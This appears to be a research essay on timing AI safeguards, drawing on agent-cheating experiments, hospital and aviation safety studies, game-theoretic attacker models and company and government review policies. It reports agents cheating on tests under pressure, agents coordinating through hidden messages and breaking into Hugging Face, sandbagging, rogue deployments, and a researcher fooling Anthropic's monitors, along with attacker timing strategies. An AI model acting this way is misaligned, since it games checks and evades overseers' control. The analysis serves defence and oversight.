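Ozer and Nti registered their predictions and methods before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Across the five models in the registered test (all but Kimi and Gemini), pressure raised the odds of cheating by about 76%, but after correction for testing several predictions at once, this increase could be due to chance. A later breakdown by type of pressure is more informative. The three registered models that cheated did so in 68% of tasks without pressure, 86% after being told of repeated failure and 67% under threat of shutdown. This analysis needs repeating because Ozer and Nti chose it after seeing the results.

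If the 86% figure is correct, cheating per task is about 1.3 times as common after repeated failure as in ordinary conditions. The choice of model mattered far more, since the two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts and Gemini always did. A company worried about pressure on its agents might gain more from changing the model than from reducing the pressure on it.

The instructions had an even larger effect. In a further 280 runs, Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should report any conflict, and told it that reporting one was acceptable. No agent cheated, compared with 88% of the matching runs for the five models that had cheated before. This test was also added without being registered, but an effect that large is very unlikely to be chance. The safeguard's weakness is that the sentence described the exact trap in the task.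 An operator who had already noticed the contradiction could correct the test instead, and nobody can write a sentence for every conflict in advance.

Ozer and Nti tested time pressure only by asking models what they would do in imagined dilemmas. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the improper shortcut in 1 of 700 answers, so time pressure could hardly have affected those answers. This is only weakly reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 such dilemmas but then cheated in 86% of the programming tasks. The models in PropensityBench showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. When asked directly, they said more than 99% of the time that the forbidden tool was not allowed.

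Other experiments found that agents also break rules without a deadline. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) had agents plan trips under rules on things like budgets and room types. The agents broke more rules when the researchers extended the task past 50 steps or made the tools fail occasionally. In some cases, the agents may have forgotten a rule during a long task rather than decided to ignore it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models performance targets that were easier to hit by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models had rates of at least 25%. Both versions of each scenario put pressure on the agent to meet a target, so these figures show how common violations are under pressure but not how much the pressure increases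 them.

### Deadlines that really cut off the work

The agents in PropensityBench read about deadlines, but the deadlines did not shorten their working time. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) tested coding agents under real time limits as they wrote software tests. With 60 seconds, only 10.5% of their Java tests and 5.5% of their Python tests ran successfully on average. They did much better with more time, mainly because they could run their tests, see what failed and fix it. On the Java tasks, agents averaged 7.5 rounds of work in 60 seconds and 18.4 in 300 seconds.

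The time limit harmed these agents' work by cutting off checking and repair, which come last. Hurried drug reviewers seem to lose their last steps in the same way. Nothing tempted the agents to break a rule. When an agent runs out of time like this, its work visibly fails, at least when somebody tries to run it. An agent that skips a safety check and still delivers something that appears to work would be more dangerous.

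The missing experiment would change only the deadline and keep the task, the number of rounds and the failing tool the same. It would be cheap, since the 600 registered runs cost Ozer and Nti $14.23. Until someone does it, repeated failure is a better-supported warning sign than a short deadline. Repeated failure also fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had spent days on hacking tasks that were often impossible. This kind of vulnerable period isn't tied to a known date, but a company could catch it by counting an agent's failed attempts automatically and having a person look at the run after, say, the tenth.

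### Handing over patients

When a hospital shift ends, the outgoing doctor has to brief the incoming one on every patient, and anything left out can harm a patient. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a standard procedure for these briefings, called I-PASS, in nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

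Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and practised with role-play. Senior doctors then watched their handovers and commented. Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records, incident reports and daily staff surveys for six months before the programme and the same calendar months after it, which removes seasonal differences from the comparison.

Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took hardly any longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

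The study had no control group. The hospitals started at three different times, so those still waiting could have served as a comparison, as in the study of hospital mergers, but the main analysis compared each hospital with its own past. Errors might have fallen anyway. Injuries that no doctor could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), which is some reason to doubt this, but a general improvement in care might also have left those unchanged. The nurses knew which period they were in, but the doctors who classified the suspected errors did not.

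The effect also varied widely between sites. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine, and at one of the others they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, an increase that could be due to chance. The largest fall was from 54.0 to 29.8. Without that site, the overall reduction would be about 17%, which is still substantial for a few hours of training.

Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that written handovers were still much more complete 18 months after surgeons adopted the I-PASS method, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly. Many other factors affect those outcomes, so a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

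AI companies also hand over unfinished problems. OpenAI's responders in July 2026 apparently did not know about the agents' messages that colleagues had noticed in May. An I-PASS-style handover note would have had to include a contingency plan, such as stopping the run if the messages came back. The receiving team would also have had to repeat the plan aloud as a quick check that they understood it.

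### The surgical checklist

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals in eight countries that had tried a 19-item surgical checklist. Staff stop at fixed points, such as just before the first cut, to confirm details like the patient's identity and the planned procedure. Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, according to *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, a 47% reduction that made the checklist famous and that *Surgical checklists* also reports.

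Ontario then introduced checklists across the province. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the months before and after in a far larger group, with 109,341 patients before and about 106,000 after. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes that deaths fell by only 8.5%, which could be due to chance. A 47% reduction would have been easy to detect with that many patients.

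Neither study had a separate control group, so it is hard to say which result is closer to the truth. (The cardiac paper describes the 2009 study as randomised, but that study compared periods before and after the checklist was introduced.) The hospitals in the earlier study volunteered and had researchers helping them, and some were in poor countries, where there was more room for improvement. Ontario's hospitals had less help and less room for improvement.

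They also had to report how often they used the checklist, and nearly all reported using it almost every time. That figure counts completed forms, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing, and the form will look the same as one from a team that stopped and talked. *Surgical checklists* is very positive about the checklist overall but accepts that hospitals have not always implemented it well.

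Later results are just as mixed. The heart hospital in the cardiac paper linked its own checklist to 62% fewer deaths, but teams may skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes one American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell by half but overall deaths did not change (0.9% before, 1% after). A checklist probably helps where staff use it properly and had been leaving out something important, but ordering people to use one seems to do much less.

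### When the inspectors arrive

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these visits to study what happens when staff are suddenly on their best behaviour. They compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after.

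Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.22. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. Across the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, a gap of 0.12 points amounts to roughly 290 fewer deaths.

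This study has the best comparison of the four medical studies, although it also lacks a separate comparison group of hospitals. Patients can't choose an inspection week and hospitals can't schedule one, so the timing is close to random. The weeks afterwards are also a check, because a lasting improvement in medicine would not disappear when the inspectors left.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the benefit faded soon after the visits and did not show up in most of the things inspectors look for, such as hospital infections. The researchers suspect that doctors pay more attention when someone is watching. That would resemble the effect of the auditor notice on GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, although the notice had no effect on three of the other models.

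The result suggests that staff at an AI company can be more vigilant for a week and that this does some good. A launch may produce that vigilance without any new rule. But the gain was small, less than 2% of deaths, and did not last. A company whose launch periods cover nearly half the year can't expect its staff to treat each one like a surprise inspection.

### Quiet cockpits and frozen software

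Aviation has a well-known safeguard for critical moments. Since 1981, US airline crews have had to avoid non-essential conversation and tasks during taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruising. The rule followed accidents such as a 1974 crash near Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed more than 70 people. The pilots had chatted about politics and used cars during the approach.

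The reasoning is persuasive, because crews have the most to do and the least time to recover near the ground. The evidence is weaker than for I-PASS. Flying has become much safer since 1981, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and no airline has kept a comparison group of crews exempt from the rule. The rule is easy to follow, though. The altimeter shows when it applies, it lasts for minutes at a time, and the cockpit voice recorder can show whether the crew obeyed.

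Software companies have a similar practice, the release freeze, in which they stop changing their systems over Christmas or before a big sale. Critics say this only piles up changes, which then go out together in a larger and riskier release. They often cite DORA, a long-running research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software teams about how they work. Teams that frequently release small changes have generally reported fewer failures and faster recovery than teams that release rarely. But these results are self-reported, and good engineers may simply release more often and also have fewer failures. The surveys also don't compare weeks with and without a freeze.

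To illustrate the critics' argument, suppose a team releases five changes a day, each with a 1% chance of causing a fault. On an ordinary day, the chance of at least one fault is about 5%. After a freeze of ten working days, 50 changes are waiting, and if the team releases them all at once, the chance is about 40%. Engineers would also have 50 possible causes to search through instead of five.

With or without the freeze, the team should expect half a fault for every 50 changes. The freeze moves those faults to the day it ends, which becomes a new window of vulnerability. This can still be worthwhile, because a shop would much rather have a fault in January, when its engineers are at their desks, than on its busiest day of the year. The team could keep this benefit and avoid most of the new vulnerability by releasing the waiting changes a few at a time.

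A freeze on changes around the launch of an AI model would have to exempt security fixes, because otherwise the company couldn't repair a safeguard that users had just bypassed.

### Tying a safeguard to a moment

A safeguard of this kind seems to work best when everyone can tell that the moment has come. Shift changes, first incisions and altitudes are easy to recognise, and so is the start of a transfer of model weights, since somebody has to lift the limit on outgoing data. A crisis is much harder to recognise from inside. OpenAI's staff did not know in June 2026 that they were two weeks away from a break-in, so a rule that applied "in a crisis" would not have helped them, but one that applied to any alert about an agent with administrator control would have.

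The safeguard also has to specify what people should do. I-PASS lists what to say, and the sentence that ended the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment told agents which instruction took priority. "Take extra care during launch week" specifies neither an action nor a priority. A company could instead have a named engineer check every contractor's access on the day before the announcement, or have a second person watch the outgoing data during a transfer and confirm afterwards that the limit is back in place. The inspection study is a partial exception, since deaths fell without any specific new task, but the effect was small and brief.

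Ontario's experience suggests that a good procedure achieves little if staff follow it only superficially. The I-PASS researchers examined 432 written handover documents and listened to recordings of 207 handover sessions to find out what the doctors had actually passed on, rather than relying on forms. Handovers improved at all nine sites but errors fell significantly at only six, so observing the procedure was not enough to show that it worked. A company that adds a check before launches should therefore watch some of the checks being done and also count how often they stop anything. If a review has approved 40 launches in a row without asking for a change, either the launches all met the standard or the reviewers are approving them without examining them properly. Planting a deliberate fault in the next set of documents would be a quick way to find out.

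## Formal models: when attackers strike and how to spread safeguards over time

Unlike a hospital adopting a checklist, an AI company has to plan for attackers who may adapt to its safeguards. An attacker who notices that the company watches closely in launch week can strike in another week. Political scientists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of such choices. These models can show which plan follows from a set of assumptions and how much a company would lose if one of them were wrong, but they can't show how often attacks happen.

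### Saving secret access for the right moment

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, take the point of view of an attacker who already has a secret way into a target's computers, such as a software flaw nobody else knows about or a cooperative insider. The attacker knows what is at stake today, but only the odds of what will be at stake later. Using the access may give it away. Waiting is also risky, because the target may find and fix the flaw in the meantime. The model has four main quantities:

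- Stealth (S) is the chance that the access will still work in the next period, say a year from now, if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it alone.
- The discount (w) is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today, typically about 0.9.
- The threshold (T) is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will use the access.

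The value of the access, V, is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Here s is the current stakes, Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that they reach the threshold, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The first half of the equation covers periods in which the attacker strikes, collects the gain and keeps the access with probability S. The second half covers periods in which the attacker waits and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives:

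V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

In one of the paper's examples, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and the discount is 0.9. The attacker's best threshold is 3, which means striking on four of the six rolls and gaining 4.5 per strike on average. The access is then worth 3 ÷ (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77, compared with 5.47 for striking every year and 2.94 for striking only on a 6. Waiting for a roll of at least 3 therefore adds only about 5% to the value of striking every year.

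Waiting helps more when a few events matter far more than the rest. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same formula gives a best threshold of 8, and waiting adds about 24%. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that low stealth, high persistence and very large stakes in rare events all favour waiting. An attacker should therefore save access that would last for years but that a single use would expose. When the stakes never change, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, an attacker should use the access immediately and for as long as it works. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude through thousands of replaceable accounts also had little reason to wait, since losing one account did them little harm.

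A simple version of the model can be applied to an AI company. Suppose that using the access always exposes it, and that a launch is worth ten times as much to the attacker as an ordinary week. Ignoring the discount, the attacker gains more on average by saving the access for the launch if it has more than a 10% chance of lasting until then. If the launch is 26 weeks away, even access with a 50% chance of disappearing every eight weeks has slightly more than a 10% chance of lasting. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that access doesn't have to be very durable to be worth saving.

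The best moment to attack also depends on what the attacker wants. A saboteur who wants to embarrass the company would probably choose launch day. A thief who wants the weights gains most once training has finished, which may be weeks or months before the model is announced.

### How long secret access lasts in 2026

Persistence used to be high. Axelrod and Iliev mention hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, of which other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% in three years. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's ability to find software flaws, cites a later estimate of the rediscovery rate, 5.7% a year, which implies a yearly persistence of about 0.94.

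AI may be lowering persistence. Lbath and colleagues found that from July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws per month that were at least ten years old as they did in 2025. If the rate at which others rediscover a secret flaw rose by the same factor, persistence would fall to between 0.52 and 0.70. In Axelrod and Iliev's table, which sets stealth at half of persistence, the best threshold is 3 when persistence is 0.9 and 2 when it is 0.7. At 0.5, striking at every opportunity is about as good as any other plan. A fall in persistence would therefore give attackers less reason to save access for a launch instead of using it straight away.

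This conversion is crude. Outside the Linux kernel, the age of a flaw is known for only 2 to 3% of records, and defenders may not be finding the flaws that attackers have saved. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the large US firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The proportion of these flaws that attackers used in the first month after the firms disclosed them dropped by roughly two thirds. The main reason was that proportionally fewer of them were already under attack on the day of disclosure. But the number of exploited flaws did not change.

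Mosk thinks Mythos found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. If so, the firms deprived attackers of future ways in but left many of the flaws that attackers were saving for later. Attackers who feared losing this saved access should have hurried to use it, but the number of exploited flaws shows no such rush. Lbath and colleagues also found that the time from disclosure to attack has not become noticeably shorter. These findings don't rule out a loss of saved access, because neither study would show that an attacker had been saving a flaw that a firm then fixed.

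### What a quiet period can hide

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four historical cases. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. But its designers hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, such a weapon is best used early, and the attackers apparently did use it early.

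One case from outside computing does not fit the model. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan during a dispute over a detained trawler captain. China's dominance of the market would probably have lasted for years, but using it once led other countries to invest in their own production. Under the model, China should have waited for a more important dispute. Attackers may therefore strike earlier than is optimal under the model. The cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth and persistence after the events.

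They warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. This is a problem for the relative rate, because an attacker who is saving access for a major launch causes no incidents in ordinary weeks or at minor launches. A company with no recorded incidents may therefore still have an intruder. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that attackers often use the most valuable flaws against targets that produce no public breach data.

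### Schedules that an attacker can learn

In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked it and landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) recounts that the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays. The co-pilot may not have known this, but anyone who did could have planned around it. Attackers could plan in the same way around a company that strengthens its security for launch week and always relaxes it the following Monday.

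van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, turned this problem into a game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of something such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by paying for a move. For a password, the attacker's move is to steal it and the defender's is to reset it. Neither sees the other's moves as they happen, and a player has to move to find out who was in control. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the cost of the moves.

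*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, argues against the common policy of resetting passwords every 90 days. If an attacker can find out when the last reset took place, they can steal each new password a day after the reset and control the account for 89 days out of 90.

The defender does better by varying the intervals at random around the same average. With a suitable random pattern, called exponential, knowing the date of the last reset gives no clue to the date of the next. If the attacker steals the password every δ days and the defender resets it λ times a day on average, then:

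attacker's share of time = (1 − e^(−λδ)) ÷ (λδ)

When both move every 90 days on average, the attacker is in control 63% of the time instead of about 99%, without any extra resets by the defender. The attacker could raise the share to 85% by stealing the password every 30 days, but that would take three times as many thefts.

A defender who can reset easily can do even better by resetting so often that a rational attacker gives up. If a theft is worthwhile only when it gives the attacker more than ten days of control, resetting more often than every ten days makes every theft a loss. Resets are easy when, for instance, engineers can restore a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a clean copy within minutes.

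Random timing isn't always best. Van Dijk and colleagues find that regular resets from a random starting date beat random intervals with the same average if the attacker learns nothing during the game. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) finds that regular defence can be the best response even when the attacker can watch the defender, in a model where both sides have strictly limited resources. Random timing also does little against an attacker who can check for access without using any resources. Someone who tries a stolen password every morning will notice a reset within a day, whatever the schedule. Bowers and colleagues therefore also advise defenders to hide the timing of their moves, which is harder when the attacker is an insider.

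The basic game assumes that control is worth the same every day, so it has no launches. A company that expects some weeks to be more dangerous also has to decide how much protection to give each week.

### Dividing a year's safeguards

This example uses invented numbers. A company has 50 ordinary weeks in a year, each with a possible loss of 1, and two launch weeks, each with a possible loss of 10. Spending an amount s on safeguards in a week multiplies that week's loss by e^(−s), so each unit spent removes 63% of the remaining loss. The company can spend 52 units over the year. With no safeguards, it would lose 70.

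If it spends 1 unit every week, it loses 70 × e^(−1), or 25.8. But an extra bit of spending would then prevent ten times as much loss in a launch week as in an ordinary one, so the company should move money towards the launches until the benefit is the same in every week:

1 × e^(−ordinary spending) = 10 × e^(−launch spending)

This happens when a launch week gets ln 10, or about 2.30, more spending than an ordinary week. To stay within the budget, the company spends 0.91 in each ordinary week and 3.21 in each launch week. Every week then has a remaining loss of about 0.40, and the total for the year is 20.9, 19% less than with even spending.

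Cromwell and Drozd (2008), in *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*, proposed the same principle for US emergency funds, part of which then went to states in equal shares regardless of what each had to protect. Their rule is to allocate funds so that one more dollar would reduce expected loss by the same amount at every target.

A launch week gets about 3.5 times as much of the budget as an ordinary week, but the ordinary weeks together get 88% of it. If the company spent everything on the two launches, it would lose about 50, nearly twice as much as with even spending. After the first few units of spending, a launch week has hardly any loss left to prevent, while the other 50 weeks would have no protection.

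### Guessing the wrong weeks

Suppose the company is wrong about which weeks are dangerous. The two weeks with a possible loss of 10 are really evaluation weeks, which it has treated as ordinary, and launch weeks are no worse than any others. The split that was best for launches now leaves a loss of 27.4, more than the 25.8 from even spending. Most of the increase comes from the two evaluation weeks, which lose about 4 each. OpenAI made a mistake of this kind before July 2026, when it monitored everyday coding more closely than its hacking tests.

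Compared with spending evenly, guessing correctly which weeks are dangerous saves 4.9, while guessing wrong adds 1.7. If the dangerous weeks must be either launches or evaluations, spending more on launch weeks is better than spending evenly as long as the company sees at least a 26% chance that launches are the dangerous ones.

The defender can do better still by adding protection in both sets of weeks. If it thinks launch weeks and evaluation weeks are equally likely to be the dangerous ones, it should spend 0.87 in each ordinary week and 2.57 in each of the four suspected weeks. It then loses 21.8 whichever suspicion is correct, only 0.9 more than if it had known.

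| How the company spends | Year's loss if launches are dangerous | Year's loss if evaluations are dangerous | Loss in the worst week if launches are dangerous | Loss in the worst week if evaluations are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 25.8 | 25.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Extra in launch weeks | 20.9 | 27.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Extra in launch and evaluation weeks | 21.8 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Everything in launch weeks | 50.0 | 68.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

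This works because there are only four suspected weeks. A company that suspected half the weeks in the year would have much less to spend on each, so it would spend almost evenly across the year.

### An attacker who chooses the week

The yearly totals are a suitable measure for accidents and for attackers who strike regardless of the company's schedule. An attacker who plans a single attack and knows that schedule will pick the week with the largest remaining loss. When spending is even, that is a launch week, with a remaining loss of 3.7 compared with 0.37 in an ordinary week. Under the best split, the remaining loss is 0.40 in every week, so the attacker gains nothing by timing the attack.

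Against this attacker, spending evenly is worse than spending everything on the launches. The attacker's best target is a launch week worth 3.7 if the company spends evenly, but only an ordinary week worth 1 if it guards just its launches. The ranking reverses for yearly totals, so the better of these two options depends on whether the company is mainly worried about accidents or a determined opponent. In this example, the best split is the right choice for both.

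That is partly luck, because in this formula the loss that remains in a week equals the loss that one more unit of spending would prevent, so equalising one also equalises the other. With a different formula, the plan with the lowest total might leave some weeks more attractive to the attacker than others. The attacker may also value the weeks differently from the company. A thief might care most about a finished but unreleased model, while the company worries most about an embarrassing launch.

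*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models attackers who choose how much effort to make as well as where to attack. Stronger defences can lead these attackers to reduce their effort because the attack has become less profitable, or to increase it to compensate. The example ignores this response, so a real company might get more or less protection from its launch spending than the formula predicts.

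### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the company knows its possible losses. In practice, it would have to guess whether those losses are ten times as large in a launch week as in an ordinary one, or only three times. The extra spending justified in a launch week is the natural logarithm of that ratio, so it rises slowly, from 1.1 for a ratio of 3 to 2.3 for 10 and 3.4 for 30. A rough estimate of the ratio is therefore useful, provided the company correctly identifies which weeks have higher possible losses.

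It also assumes that each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before. Zhuang and Bier make the same assumption but acknowledge that some defences do little until spending reaches a minimum level. For example, an alert system does little if nobody is awake to read the alerts. If a company can't afford to staff a night shift all year, staffing it fully during launch weeks would be more useful than staffing it partially every week.

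Safeguards also have to be easy to move. A company can assign more computing power to monitoring within hours, but a new security analyst may need months to learn its systems. In *Quasi-regular sequences and optimal schedules for security games* (2016), a guard has to travel between the places it protects and protects none of them on the way. Staff who switch from watching a training run to preparing for a launch probably also lose some time, and frequent moves would cancel part of the benefit of moving them.

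The example assumes that what the company does in one week has no effect on the others. But overtime before a launch can leave the security team tired the week after, and some safeguards, such as a limit on outgoing data, protect every week at little extra cost once built. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses a similar choice between guarding individual sites and paying for border defence or intelligence, which can protect all of them. A company should probably pay for the safeguards that work all year before deciding how to divide the rest of its budget among the weeks.

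The most doubtful assumption may be that nobody breaks in during one week and waits until another to do damage. Farhang and Grossklags found exact discovery times for 150 publicly reported hacking and malware incidents, all from 2016 or earlier. Victims took 198 days on average to discover the attack, and only a third did so within 60 days. If an intruder who gets in during an ordinary week has a 50% chance of still being there at the next launch, and the launch safeguards can't detect someone already inside, an ordinary break-in could cost the company 5 on average instead of 1. The best split then becomes 0.97 in an ordinary week and 1.67 in a launch week, which is much closer to even spending.

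The company can reduce this danger by replacing passwords and keys and rebuilding important machines just before a launch. An attacker could predict the timing of this reset, but would have to break in again afterwards and do the damage within days. Farhang and Grossklags found exact figures for the time between a break-in and the theft of data in only five incidents, and the times ranged from two days to two months. An intruder who relied on a stolen password might therefore miss the launch. The reset would do much less against an attacker who has saved an unknown software flaw, because the rebuilt machines would still have it.

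## How companies and governments time their safeguards now

AI companies don't publish how they divide their security budgets over the year. They do publish safety policies that commit them to test a model, report on it or stop work on it at certain times, and California, New York and the European Union have added their own rules. Many of these checks take place when a company releases a model. Others run continuously or every few months. Companies have also tried to make dangerous moments shorter or less harmful, such as by deciding in advance when they will stop a training run. Written rules are better evidence of what a company has promised than of what its staff do, so the few occasions when a company had to apply its own rules deserve the most weight.

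### Checks at release

Of the twelve company safety policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set times for testing models, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had conditions for halting both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development. Under such a policy, a company could withhold a dangerous model from the public but still have it stolen.

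The US government also times its checks around a model's release. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Participating developers let the government examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

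The 30 days therefore come before a restricted release, which may be long before the public gets the model, if it ever does. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. If the framework had existed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the government could have had the model as early as 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not qualify.

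The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale, so the government has also intervened after release. Officials were refusing to release information on the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), so outsiders can't easily find out how much time the government's testers get.

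There is a good case for checking at release. Releases are public, so outsiders know when to ask for test results, but they may never learn that a company skipped a test between releases. Managers also have to decide whether to go ahead with a release, so a bad result can still change what they do. Finally, some harms arise only when many people use a model. The update that made GPT-4o flatter people would have mattered much less if only OpenAI's staff had used it.

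### Harm before any launch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued that testing a powerful AI model just before launch comes too late, because the model can cause harm before then. A thief can steal a model that the company has never released, or an employee can misuse it. The model itself can pursue goals nobody intended, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the people who use them. METR compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses the results.

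METR also noted that a company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, and stop employees from misusing it by ending internal use. But stopping training does not end the risk of theft, because the weights stay valuable until somebody deletes them.

METR wanted companies to keep release tests. In its footnotes, it called them "likely a necessary measure", though not a sufficient one, and said it stressed other policies because companies had neglected them. The dispute is therefore mostly about where to put extra effort. METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security, monitoring of internal use and stronger whistleblower protections.

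The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came mostly from a research model that OpenAI had not released, which supports METR's point about models that misbehave before launch. There is less public evidence on the other two dangers, since no frontier company is known to have had an unreleased model's weights stolen or to have had an employee use such a model to cause a catastrophe.

Some rules now apply at the point METR recommended. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier models, require developers to review their safeguards when deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally", according to Delaney and colleagues. Neither law sets a minimum standard for those safeguards, but companies must follow the plans they write.

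Anthropic already had a check of this kind. It reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff began using the model, partly to see whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. That is very short even compared with the hurried tests before some launches, but the review comes before the model gets access to the company's code.

Some of a company's models can also miss all of these checks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the example of a variant that a small research team uses for safety experiments and never intends to release. Stronger security rules usually take effect when a test shows that a model has passed a threshold, so they never apply to a model that nobody tests. The essay proposes an automatic process that sorts every internal model by risk and selects some for full testing. It also proposes stronger security by default for any internal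 model that is riskier than the company's best public one.

### Reviewing whole companies

After criticising release tests, METR began trying an alternative. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically "as an entity", instead of assessing one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

For the first review, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission). The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort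 to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, which roughly correspond to the reasoning a model writes down, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A test of a single model before launch would probably have missed this weakness, because it was in Anthropic's monitoring rather than in any particular model.

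METR considers periodic reviews "much more promising" than reviews at release for judging the risk from misaligned models. It takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it was raising money for this work, so it isn't a neutral judge. Its access depends on the companies' consent, and a company with something to hide could decline.

An entire incident can also happen between reviews that are held every few months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so the whole episode fell between the two exercises.

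The chance that a review happens to fall within a window is easy to work out if the review takes a single day, its date is unrelated to the window, and the window is shorter than the gap between reviews:

chance of overlap = length of the window ÷ time between reviews

The episode at OpenAI lasted 68 days, from the first message on 12 May to the final alert on 19 July. A six-monthly review would have had about a 37% chance of falling within that period, and a three-monthly review about a 75% chance. If engineers lift a limit on outgoing data for six hours to move some weights, a three-monthly review has about a 0.3% chance of happening during those hours. Reviewers may find a closed window by searching old records, but by then any damage is done. Periodic reviews therefore work well for slow problems, such as weak monitoring, but poorly for brief ones.

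### Anthropic's risk reports

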